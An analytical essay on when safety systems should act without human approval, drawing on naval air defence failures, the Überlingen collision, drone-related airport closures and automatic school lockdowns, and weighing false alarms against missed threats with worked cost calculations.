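The Phalanx was on standby throughout. Nobody had put it in manual mode, in which it would have recommended a shot. The crew had 11 minutes between radar contact and the first hit, including about four after the jet turned, which is a long time in missile defence. They used some of it badly. The ship's second-in-command, who had come in to discuss paperwork, was sitting at the weapons console when an ensign needed it. The software that should have tracked aircraft automatically was not working, and the captain had not formally reported the fault.

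Switching the Phalanx gun to automatic might not have been enough to save the ship. According to an analysis for the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society, the gun "might have" stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned side-on. The missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the ship never turned. The gun had also failed one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it to check its calibration since 22 March.

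Soon after the attack, officials suspected a worse fault, and Associated Press' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* quotes one who said that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. Sharp's finding that the gun was only on standby explains more simply why no alarm sounded. He concluded that the ship's weapons and sensors could have defended it "if properly employed", according to Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

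False alarms may have contributed to the miss. The ship had a separate receiver for detecting missiles' radar signals, but its operator had switched off the warning sound, which he said went off too easily and distracted him from other work. It is unclear whether the receiver detected the Exocets, but the operator would probably have left the sound on that night if harmless signals had set it off less often.

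### What automatic fire would have risked in the Gulf

In the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel said his crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because on automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Iraqi jets had flown 330 similar attack missions in the previous nine months against shipping that traded with Iran. Including the attack on the Stark, about one mission in 331, or 0.3%, ended in an attack on an American warship. Suppose the ship could have saved all 37 sailors by shooting down the Mirage with its long-range missiles, and that a mistaken shot would have killed one pilot. Counting only lives, the cost rule justifies firing when the chance of an attack is above 1/38, or 2.6%. Firing at every Iraqi jet on such a mission would therefore have been wrong,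 even before counting the damage to relations with Iraq.

The jet's turn towards the ship makes an attack more likely. If one harmless mission in 20 included a similar turn (an invented figure), there would have been about 16 or 17 harmless turns for each real attack, and the chance of an attack would have been nearly 6%. That is high enough to justify firing if only lives are counted, and more than high enough to justify a radio warning and putting a gun on automatic.

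The Phalanx posed less risk to passing jets than the long-range missiles did, because it fires only at objects that come close and are heading for the ship. Brindel's worry was therefore mainly about friendly aircraft flying low nearby. A gun left on automatic for all nine months would have been ready to fire for about 6,600 hours. If the crew had switched it on for ten minutes each time an Iraqi mission came near the ship, the total would have been about 55 hours even if every mission had done so. That would have cut the risk to friendly aircraft by more than 99%, if they were equally likely to pass at any time.

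Three days before the attack on the USS Stark, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew could have undone these steps within minutes. The attack on the Stark is good evidence for a rule that prepares a ship's defences whenever an armed aircraft approaches, but much weaker evidence for leaving a gun on automatic every day.

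### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. GAO's staff checked the Army's explanation against the program code, so the cause is unusually well established.

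After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer discarded the radar's later echoes from the missile.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply that it lost about 0.0000000954 seconds in each tenth of a second. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second:

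3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers about 687 metres in that time. GAO calculated the error for several running times.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts are based on a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had moved by half its width, which took about 20 hours, and by 100 hours the shift was five times that limit.

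Automatic fire would not have saved the barracks. The battery had no track of the Scud, so it had no target to fire at and an officer had no engagement to approve. More automatic firing would also have added some risk to friendly aircraft on every other day of the war.

Restarting the system would have fixed the problem by setting the clock back to zero. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time. The battery's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. On 11 February, the Army learned from Israeli data that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long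 that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

An automatic warning to the crew eight hours after the last restart could have prevented the failure without endangering any aircraft, but someone would first have had to realise that running time mattered.

### Four minutes at Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. At 5:35 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation report of more than 4,500 pages, but the Army withheld more than half of it.

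About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received a warning that militias on social media had discussed a drone attack. At 5:31 a.m. the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and a powerful camera were following an American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and the attack drone struck four minutes later.

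Early accounts of the cause differed. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported that troops had mistaken the attacking drone for the returning American one. A few days later, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, by Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, described an initial assessment that the defences had failed to detect the drone. The full investigation found that the radar had detected an object and the crew had failed to question it. Some doubt remains, because members of the watch team said they never saw the drone on their screens. They described two other objects, which they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter.

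The investigators blamed the operations centre's leaders and crew, but they also found that the radars could not classify objects as drones. The night crew was exhausted after 12-hour shifts. An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Four months earlier, a higher headquarters had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. It also refused a request for a better radar.

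Tower 22 could not have fired automatically because it had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones, and it is unclear whether that would have stopped the drone that hit it. A gun set to fire at any unidentified object would have relied on a radar that could not tell a drone from a bird. The gun could have shot down the base's own drones as they came and went, which would have been mostly a financial loss, but it could also have hit helicopters flying to the base and killed people aboard.

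The case for an automatic siren is much stronger, since four minutes is long enough for most people to reach a bunker, but birds could trigger false alarms. Suppose a siren linked directly to the radar gave one false alarm a night and kept each of the base's 350 troops awake for ten minutes. Many commanders would accept the roughly 58 hours of lost sleep per alarm to save three lives. But after 100 false alarms, many soldiers would stay in bed when the siren sounded.

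The software could instead give the watch team one minute to identify each approaching object, and sound the siren if they did not respond. If the team were distracted, the siren would still wake the base, and people would have had about three minutes to take cover. This would work if the team had overlooked the object, but not if they had seen it and identified it as a bird.

### An undetected drone at Port Shuaiba

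The best-documented missed threat of the 2026 war with Iran came on 1 March at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait where the US Army had moved an operations centre. An Iranian drone came through the roof and killed six soldiers. The Army's investigation found that the drone had not been detected by radar "or other defensive measures" and that no alarm had sounded, according to Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

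The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced that it was safe to come out, and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. The drone hit about 20 minutes later. At 50 metres per second, a typical speed for a propeller-driven attack drone, it would have covered about 60 kilometres in that time, so it was probably already in the air when the all-clear sounded.

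An empty radar screen is good evidence of safety only if the radar detects most drones. An empty screen lowers the odds that a drone is on its way by 90% if the radar detects 90% of drones, but by only 30% if it detects 30%. The published findings do not explain why someone gave the all-clear, but an automatic all-clear based on the same radar would also have been wrong.

Automatic fire would have achieved nothing without a track, and the site may have had few weapons to fire. The Army maintains that all its bases in Kuwait had "layered defense capabilities" against missiles and drones. But one soldier told Army investigators, "We didn't have anything there", and another told CBS News that he would put the site's fortification "in the none category", according to the Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026).

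The investigation's independence is also in doubt. According to The Washington Post's *Lawmakers will investigate Iranian attack that killed 6 U.S. troops* (2026), the Army first assigned it to a mid-ranking officer in the unit the drone had hit, then to a more senior officer in its parent command. The finding that no sensor detected the drone helps the watch crew but reflects badly on the commanders who chose the site. The soldiers' accounts are consistent with the finding, so it is probably right.

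### Replaying recorded tracks under different rules

The Port Shuaiba attack was one of only two by Iran that had killed American troops by early April, according to the Washington Examiner. A list of such attacks, like a list of shootdowns, leaves out the attacks that crews stopped, some of which might have succeeded under a different rule.

An armed force that logged all its tracks could also compare rules by replaying a year of tracks through the software under each rule. Wherever a person had to decide, the replay would use the crews' recorded delays. A hypothetical year might include 20 real attacks and 100,000 harmless tracks.

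| Rule | Attacks engaged in time | Harmless objects fired at |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every shot | 14 | 1 |
| Automatic only while an armed aircraft or drone is approaching | 18 | 2 |
| Always automatic | 19 | 12 |

In this example, moving from approval to limited automatic fire stops four more attacks but adds one wrongful shot, a trade-off most commanders would accept. Leaving the system on automatic all the time stops only one more attack and adds ten wrongful shots, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful shot. None of the rules stops the twentieth attack, because the sensors never detected it.

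To find attacks of that last kind, analysts need a record from another source. An American radar plane had been tracking the Mirage for nearly an hour before the Stark's own radar detected it. At Dhahran, the battery's recorded tracks alone would have shown no target, so analysts would also have needed the raw radar echoes and the clock readings.

In 1991, American commanders refused to connect portable data recorders to their Patriot units because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data showed the shift in the range gate two weeks before the Scud hit the barracks.

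A replay cannot show how a pilot would have reacted to a different rule. The Mirage that approached the Coontz may have stayed away because the crew challenged it early, and the one that attacked the Stark might also have stayed away if challenged early. Analysts also have to estimate how many shots would have hit, which requires live firing at target drones. A replay is more reliable for counting wrongful shots, because the recording shows where each harmless aircraft was when the software would have fired.

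## Should airspace be closed and flights diverted without a human decision?

Closing a runway is much easier to reverse than firing a missile, so it looks like a better candidate for automation. In civil aviation, instructions from the collision-avoidance equipment in airliner cockpits already take precedence over a human controller's. Yet people ordered all the drone closures described below, in several cases on evidence that nobody has publicly confirmed.

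### From a sighting to a closed runway

Airports learn of suspected drones from sensors and witnesses. Radar can detect a small drone several kilometres away, but a large bird can return a similar echo. Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, so they miss a drone flying a pre-programmed route without transmitting. A camera can show what the object is if it is pointed the right way and the weather is clear. Many reports come from pilots and airport staff, who may see only a light at night.

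A duty manager, the police and air traffic controllers usually assess the report together. If they judge the risk too high, controllers stop departures, put arriving aircraft into holding patterns and divert those short of fuel. An airport can stop using its own runway, but usually only a national authority can close the surrounding airspace. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, does so by publishing a temporary flight restriction.

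Airspace closures because of missiles or war usually start with intelligence or a military warning. Each government controls its own airspace, and foreign regulators can only keep their own airlines out. A government may have reasons to keep flights running, and Iran left its airspace open on the night its forces shot down Flight 752.

Software mostly handles the early steps of detecting an object, classifying it and alerting an operator. The people who decide what to do next often have more time than a missile crew. A drone detected 5 kilometres from the approach path and flying at 20 metres per second takes more than four minutes to reach it. One launched 500 metres away takes 25 seconds, and a landing airliner covers nearly 2 kilometres in that time.

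### How TCAS tells two crews to move apart

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has about half a minute to act. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to calculate their positions and closing speeds. It then estimates the time until each aircraft will be closest to its own. In a head-on encounter, this is the distance between the two aircraft divided by their closing speed.

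Above 20,000 feet, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS gives a traffic advisory when two aircraft are less than 48 seconds from their closest approach, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres per second each would be 24 kilometres apart at the first warning and 17.5 at the second. After a traffic advisory, the pilots look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb or descend, and they should reach 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking the controller.

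The two computers use radio to agree on opposite directions. The first to choose sends its choice to the other, which then has to pick the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The computers keep checking the result and can change the instruction to a faster climb or descent, or reverse it.

The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, although the autopilot can do it on some newer Airbus aircraft. The German accident investigators quoted by FlightGlobal therefore called TCAS "semi-automatic". The crew has to act, but the procedure allows them only to follow the advisory.

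If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical distance between them grows by 50 feet a second. If both crews respond to a collision warning within five seconds, they have 30 seconds left and end up about 1,500 feet apart. If both first spend 15 more seconds consulting a controller, they end up only about 750 feet apart.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet in airspace that Zurich controlled. One controller was handling two workstations about ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone line, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger called Zurich three times without getting through.

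| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

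The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was coming from the left.

Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the equipment a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing crew's manual clearly told them to follow TCAS.

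A simplified version of the encounter shows how this mixture caused the collision. In it, each crew that climbs or descends does so at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds. The controller gave the Boeing no instruction, so its crew would have stayed level if they had ignored TCAS.

| Tupolev crew follows | Boeing crew follows | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS (climbs) | TCAS (descends) | 1,500 feet |
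| Controller (descends) | Controller (stays level) | 750 feet |
| TCAS (climbs) | Controller (stays level) | 750 feet |
| Controller (descends) | TCAS (descends) | 0 feet |

The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Crews needed one rule above all, and there were good reasons to give TCAS priority. It tracks the other aircraft directly and coordinates both manoeuvres, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time. The investigators added that TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when other safeguards, including the controller, have already failed.

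FlightGlobal reports that they asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, to require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever the controller says, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. ICAO gave the advisories precedence in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Engineers later improved the software. According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 is better at reversing its advice in a "vertical chase", when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

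This is strong evidence for giving the machine priority in a narrow setting. Both aircraft carry transponders that report their altitude, the action is a brief climb or descent, and an unnecessary one usually does little harm. Most small drones carry no such transponder, so TCAS cannot detect them. TCAS also issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where an abrupt descent could be fatal. In January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. They were too low for TCAS to issue the jet's crew a resolution advisory.

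### The false alerts near Reagan National

About a month later, crews near the same airport received resolution advisories about aircraft that weren't there. In a joint letter with the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) counted ten false advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. Air Freight News' *Navy, Secret Service counter-drone technology testing* reports that a dozen or more flights were affected.

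The letter relies on an FAA briefing. FAA analysts traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular radio frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands. The agency found that the Secret Service had operated the system outside those limits without telling the FAA.

Senator Ted Cruz gave a slightly different account at a hearing that March. He said the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment on the same radio band as TCAS, despite an earlier FAA warning. The FAA's acting head replied, "Yes, sir, that's correct", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*.

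In FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, a Secret Service spokesperson said that the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area on 1 March. That denial covers only testing on one date, while the questions in the House letter cover a whole week and include whether the agency was using the equipment against a suspected drone. The FAA's account is more detailed and is based on a radio analysis, so it is probably right about the source, but a log of when the equipment was transmitting would settle the matter.

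The rule that pilots should obey TCAS still holds despite the false alerts, because a needless climb typically wastes a few minutes, while ignoring a real advisory could kill hundreds of people. The FAA already acknowledges in its training slides that TCAS "sometimes generates unnecessary" alerts. But a crew that must obey within five seconds has no time to find a fault in the system's inputs, so someone has to protect those inputs beforehand. In this case, that meant checking, before anyone switched on the counter-drone equipment near an airport, that it did not transmit on the frequencies TCAS uses.

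### Gatwick, Copenhagen and the closures of autumn 2025

Airport closures have no equivalent of the transponder reply, and officials have often relied on witnesses.

| Airport | Length of closure | Flights affected | What was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatwick, December 2018 | About 33 hours, with a brief reopening | About 1,000 | No drone and no operator |
| Copenhagen, September 2025 | About 4 hours | About 100 cancelled, others diverted | No operator named by the end of 2025 |
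| Munich, October 2025 | Overnight, two nights running | 17 cancelled and 15 diverted on the first night | Drones left before anyone identified them |
| Vilnius, October 2025 | About 6½ hours | About 30 | Balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes |

Sussex Police collected 129 reports of drones at Gatwick, south of London, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible. In 2019 they concluded that drones had flown on 12 occasions, for between 7 and 45 minutes each time. Even by that account, drones were in the air for at most nine hours, while the runway was closed for 33 hours.

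The number of witnesses is also less persuasive than it looks, because hundreds of people were searching the sky for a drone once the airport had closed, and several could have misread the same light. The police flew their own drones during the search, and their chief constable accepted that these might have caused some of the reports. False leads also led officers to hold an innocent couple for 36 hours, and the force later paid them £200,000 in compensation and costs.

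Danish police attributed the drones over Copenhagen to a capable operator, and the Danish authorities still treat them as real. *Forsvaret ruster sig efter panik* (Lindqvist, 2026) cites the armed forces as saying that unknown drones flew undisturbed in Danish airspace. The authorities do not appear to have published sensor recordings that would let outsiders check these claims. An unconfirmed drone may still have been there, particularly if the airport had no equipment to record it.

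Lithuanian officials had much better evidence at Vilnius because they recovered balloons and their cargo. Balloons drift with the wind and emit no control signal, so a detector that picks up drone radio links would have missed them.

### A party balloon near El Paso

On the night of 10 February 2026, the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace around El Paso, a Texas city on the Mexican border, for ten days. The closure began at 11:30 p.m., and the FAA lifted it at 7 a.m. In messages published in NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’*, the FAA's local traffic manager could tell the airport only that the reason was "security".

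Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, according to the Texas Tribune. The airport handles more than 100 commercial flights on a typical weekday, so the full ten-day closure would have stopped about 1,000 flights. Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reported that air ambulances had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away.

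Officials gave several explanations:

- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the military and the FAA had stopped an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drones.
- Unnamed officials said that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, had fired a borrowed military laser without coordinating with the FAA. They said the target, supposedly a cartel drone, appeared to have been a foil party balloon.
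- An administration statement said that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had closed the airspace "without alerting White House, Pentagon, or Homeland Security officials", according to Moore (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers after unprecedented FAA flight restrictions disrupt El Paso region*.
- Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico congressman, called the closure a "disproportionate response" by the FAA, which had been tracking the Pentagon's counter-drone tests for several days.

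The last three accounts are broadly compatible and suggest a dispute between agencies. According to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026), the FAA was worried about the laser's effect on civilian aircraft and had planned to meet the Pentagon about it later that month. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and could blind a pilot. On this account, the FAA closed the airspace to protect airliners from the laser rather than from a drone.

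Duffy's version is harder to reconcile with a Homeland Security message that reached airport staff that night, which said that the FAA believed the drones had been used only for surveillance or smuggling, and that no armed drones were being tracked. Duffy nevertheless said on 20 February that closing the airspace had not been a mistake (Bloomberg Government, *DOT’s Duffy Will Brief Congress Next Week on El Paso Shutdown*, 2026). Senior House Democrats complained of "conflicting reports" (Bloomberg Government, *House Democrats Seek Classified Briefing on El Paso Air Closure*, 2026). In June Vasquez was still asking for an official report (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

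On 26 February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso, used the same type of laser on a CBP drone that they mistook for a threat. The FAA closed more airspace in response (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). A shared list of government drone flights could have prevented this mistake without any new sensors.

More such disputes are possible, because Congress had recently let more law enforcement agencies bring down drones (Funk, 2026). The government has since moved towards agreeing limits in advance. In April, a safety assessment by the FAA and the Pentagon found that, with proper controls, the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft (FAA, 2026). The February closure may still have been justified, because the two agencies had not yet agreed on those controls.

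Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) reports that the April agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which should reduce emergency closures. In November five federal departments signed a wider memorandum. According to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026), the FAA quickly reviews proposed counter-drone systems under this memorandum and can restrict airspace if it thinks a system needs further precautions.

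By September the laser was in regular use. Military officials quoted in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) said it had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity at the border had fallen by three-quarters. The number of drones brought down does not measure how often crews fired at something harmless.

A rule that closes airspace whenever a sensor detects a drone would also work poorly at the border. A Homeland Security official told Congress that sensors detected about 148 drones a day within 500 metres of the border. If each detection closed the airspace nearby for half an hour, the closures would total 74 hours a day. More accurate sensors would not prevent many of these closures, because most of the detections are presumably of real drones. Officials need to know whether a drone is likely to hit an aircraft, which depends on its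 height, its course and the flights nearby.

### The detection systems Denmark bought in 2026

Denmark is trying to give its officials better information before they decide. On 19 August 2026 its defence procurement agency announced a contract with the Danish company Terma for an AI-supported command system that will link drone sensors across the country, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark procures command system against drones*. Security Today (2026) reports that military bases, civilian agencies and infrastructure operators already had sensors, but that these worked in isolation.

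Terma's software collects readings from separate sensors and merges those that appear to come from one object. AI then helps classify and rank the results, and operators decide what to do, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The merging software comes from OSL Technology, a Terma subsidiary that has been the main contractor for Heathrow Airport's counter-drone system since 2019. An earlier Danish installation combined several radars with cameras that have built-in AI models (Unmanned Airspace's *Denmark deploys Terma’s C-UAS technology across strategic sites*).

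In October the agency chose a second Danish company, Systematic, for a system that will search large amounts of information for patterns, anomalies and possible threats. It will let the armed forces and the police see the same information, from the first sighting to the end of the response. The agency did not announce a price or a start date, according to B.T.'s *Kunstig intelligens skal hjælpe Forsvaret med at opdage dronetrusler* (2026).

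Lindqvist, who saw a demonstration of Terma's equipment, reports that the AI is meant to minimise false alarms. That is plausible, but neither company appears to have published a false alarm rate or a detection rate. As a hypothetical example of what linking could achieve, suppose a radar reports 20 possible drones in a night, of which one is a drone and 19 are birds, and a linked camera confirms 90% of drones and 5% of birds. The operator would then have about two reports to examine instead of 20, and about half of those would be real, but the camera would reject one real drone in ten.

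A shared picture can also make one mislabelled flock of geese look like several independent reports, so the display should show which sensor produced each piece of evidence.

### The cost of closing and the cost of staying open

The cost rule can be applied to an airport, although nobody has good estimates of the most important numbers. Suppose an airport handles 50 flights an hour with 150 people on each, and an hour's closure delays each person by two hours on average. The total delay is 15,000 person-hours.

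Now suppose that the airspace stays open with a drone nearby. Each flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the drone, and one collision in 100 destroys the aircraft. The expected loss is 0.0075 lives. If each death takes away 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours, that is about 2,600 hours, so closing does nearly six times as much harm as it prevents. Closing prevents more harm than it causes only if the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 1,750 per flight. If there is only an even chance that the drone exists, that threshold rises to about 1 in 900.

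Closing airspace can also cause deaths by diverting medical flights, so the many people who would refuse to trade delays against deaths in this way would still have to weigh the risk to patients. If the closure lowers one patient's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.02 lives, nearly three times the loss from staying open. El Paso's closure applied to air ambulances as well as airliners. The restriction at Fort Hancock was much better designed because it let air ambulances fly with a controller's permission.

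The figures are very different for missiles, because a hit will probably kill everyone aboard. Under the same assumptions, closing the airspace for an hour is worthwhile if the chance that someone will shoot down one of that hour's 50 flights is above about 1 in 3,500. The chance could easily be higher than that when a government has just fired missiles at an enemy and expects retaliation. But that government knows about its own attack in advance, so it has hours to decide and does not need an automatic closure.

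### Which steps can run without a person

Alerting the control tower is the easiest step to automate. A false alert takes only a few seconds of a controller's attention, but controllers may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. Software could also hold take-offs for five minutes when two different kinds of sensor detect a drone in the departure path. At the airport described above, each hold would delay about four flights while the aircraft waited safely on the ground.

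Landing aircraft are harder to divert safely without a human decision. A crew told to abandon a landing has to climb away, possibly towards the drone, and may be short of fuel. A controller usually has time to check the other traffic and ask the crew about fuel. Diverting many flights or closing a city's airspace requires still more information, such as which flights are carrying patients and what the military is about to do. In El Paso, other agencies had the missing information, so a faster sensor would not have supplied it.

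Automation could also help airspace reopen. Every 30 minutes, software could show an official the latest evidence and end the closure unless the official renewed it. Officials at Gatwick would have had to renew their closure about 66 times, and someone would probably have asked when a sensor had last detected anything. Software could also notify hospitals, airlines and neighbouring airports as soon as an official signs the order.

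### What verified detection data would settle

To find out how often drone alarms are false, airports would have to save the raw radar, radio and camera recordings behind every alert. Investigators who did not take part in the decision would later classify each object as a drone, a bird, a balloon, an aircraft or unknown. They should publish the number of unknowns separately.

A year without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence only that the long-run rate is below about three a year. That is easily good enough for an automatic five-minute hold on take-offs, since three false alarms would delay flights by a total of 15 minutes, but with an automatic four-hour closure it could mean 12 hours of needless disruption a year.

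Misses need a separate test, because a log contains nothing about a drone that no sensor detected. An airport could fly test drones without telling the operators when, keeping them well away from traffic and informing the tower. If the equipment detected all of 60 such flights, the airport could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of drones like those. Officials could then treat a clear screen as evidence that the drone had gone, and reopen the runway between sightings.

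## Should schools lock down automatically when a camera or sensor reports a gun?

Automatic door locking seems suited to schools because staff can unlock a door as quickly as an airport can release a held take-off. The other effects of a lockdown are harder to reverse, since it usually alerts several hundred children that someone may be about to shoot them, and it may bring armed police. A school therefore has to decide separately whether a machine may lock the doors, announce a lockdown or call the police.

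### How a lockdown starts

Camera systems look for a gun before anyone fires it. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches images from a school's existing security cameras. The software estimates how likely an object is to be a gun, and the company's monitoring staff review anything above a set threshold before passing it to the school, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). School officials then decide whether to involve the police. A competitor, ZeroEyes, sends suspicious images to its headquarters for an employee to check, according to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*.

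Both companies therefore have a person review the software's alerts before a response begins, but a customer may be able to skip that review. The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023) reports Omnilert's claim that its software can trigger automatic responses such as notifying the police or locking doors.

Gunshot sensors react only after someone has fired, and some already lock doors without human approval. The Sheridan School District in Englewood, Colorado, which has about 1,160 pupils, installed such a system in 2020. When a sensor detects a shot, the door-control system starts a lockdown. Indoor loudspeakers repeat a message in the principal's voice, "Lockdown. Lights. Locks. Out of sight", while outdoor speakers warn people to leave the area. The sensors also send the shot's location to the police.

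All of this takes about three seconds, according to ASIS International's *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns*. The case study relies on the district's own chief operations officer and ends with a supplier's contact details, so the figure is not an independent measurement. Other districts are still buying similar equipment. In December 2026, officials in Hancock County, West Virginia, were planning to install shooting detection in all their buildings (The Intelligencer, *Hancock schools to install shooting detection system district-wide*, 2026).

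A panic button lets a staff member who has seen or heard something start the lockdown from a wall switch, a badge or a phone. This avoids misclassification by a detection system, but the staff member has to think to press the button, and the alert has to reach people. At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, the principal tried to start a lockdown through a phone app and struggled with a poor Wi-Fi signal, according to the Texas House committee that investigated the shooting.

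### How much time does automatic locking save?

A person running at 4 metres per second covers 12 metres in three seconds and 240 metres in a minute. A lockdown that starts within three seconds could therefore stop an attacker near the first corridor, while one delayed a minute for approval may start after the attacker has crossed the building.

People can take minutes to call a lockdown. In the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, nobody called one until about three minutes after the first shots, according to the state commission that investigated it. By then the gunman had shot 24 people on the ground floor. A gunshot sensor would have warned the upper floors minutes earlier, including the third floor, where he later shot ten more people.

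The locks themselves might have helped less than the warning. The Parkland gunman shot people through the windows in classroom doors and did not enter any classrooms. Locks also don't help people in the same room as the attacker, and locking the outside doors can leave pupils in the playground with a gunman and nowhere to go. Automatic locking would therefore prevent only part of the harm in a shooting, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

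Sheridan's system also has a fault that makes false alarms more disruptive. It treats the district's buildings as one, so a shot near a sensor in one school locks down every site. If each of five sites produced one false alarm every five years, every pupil in the district would go through about one false lockdown a year. The district can reverse the electronic locking instantly, but ending the lockdown may take much longer, because pupils there learn to open the door only to the police and each room has to wait for an officer.

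### What happened at Kenwood High School

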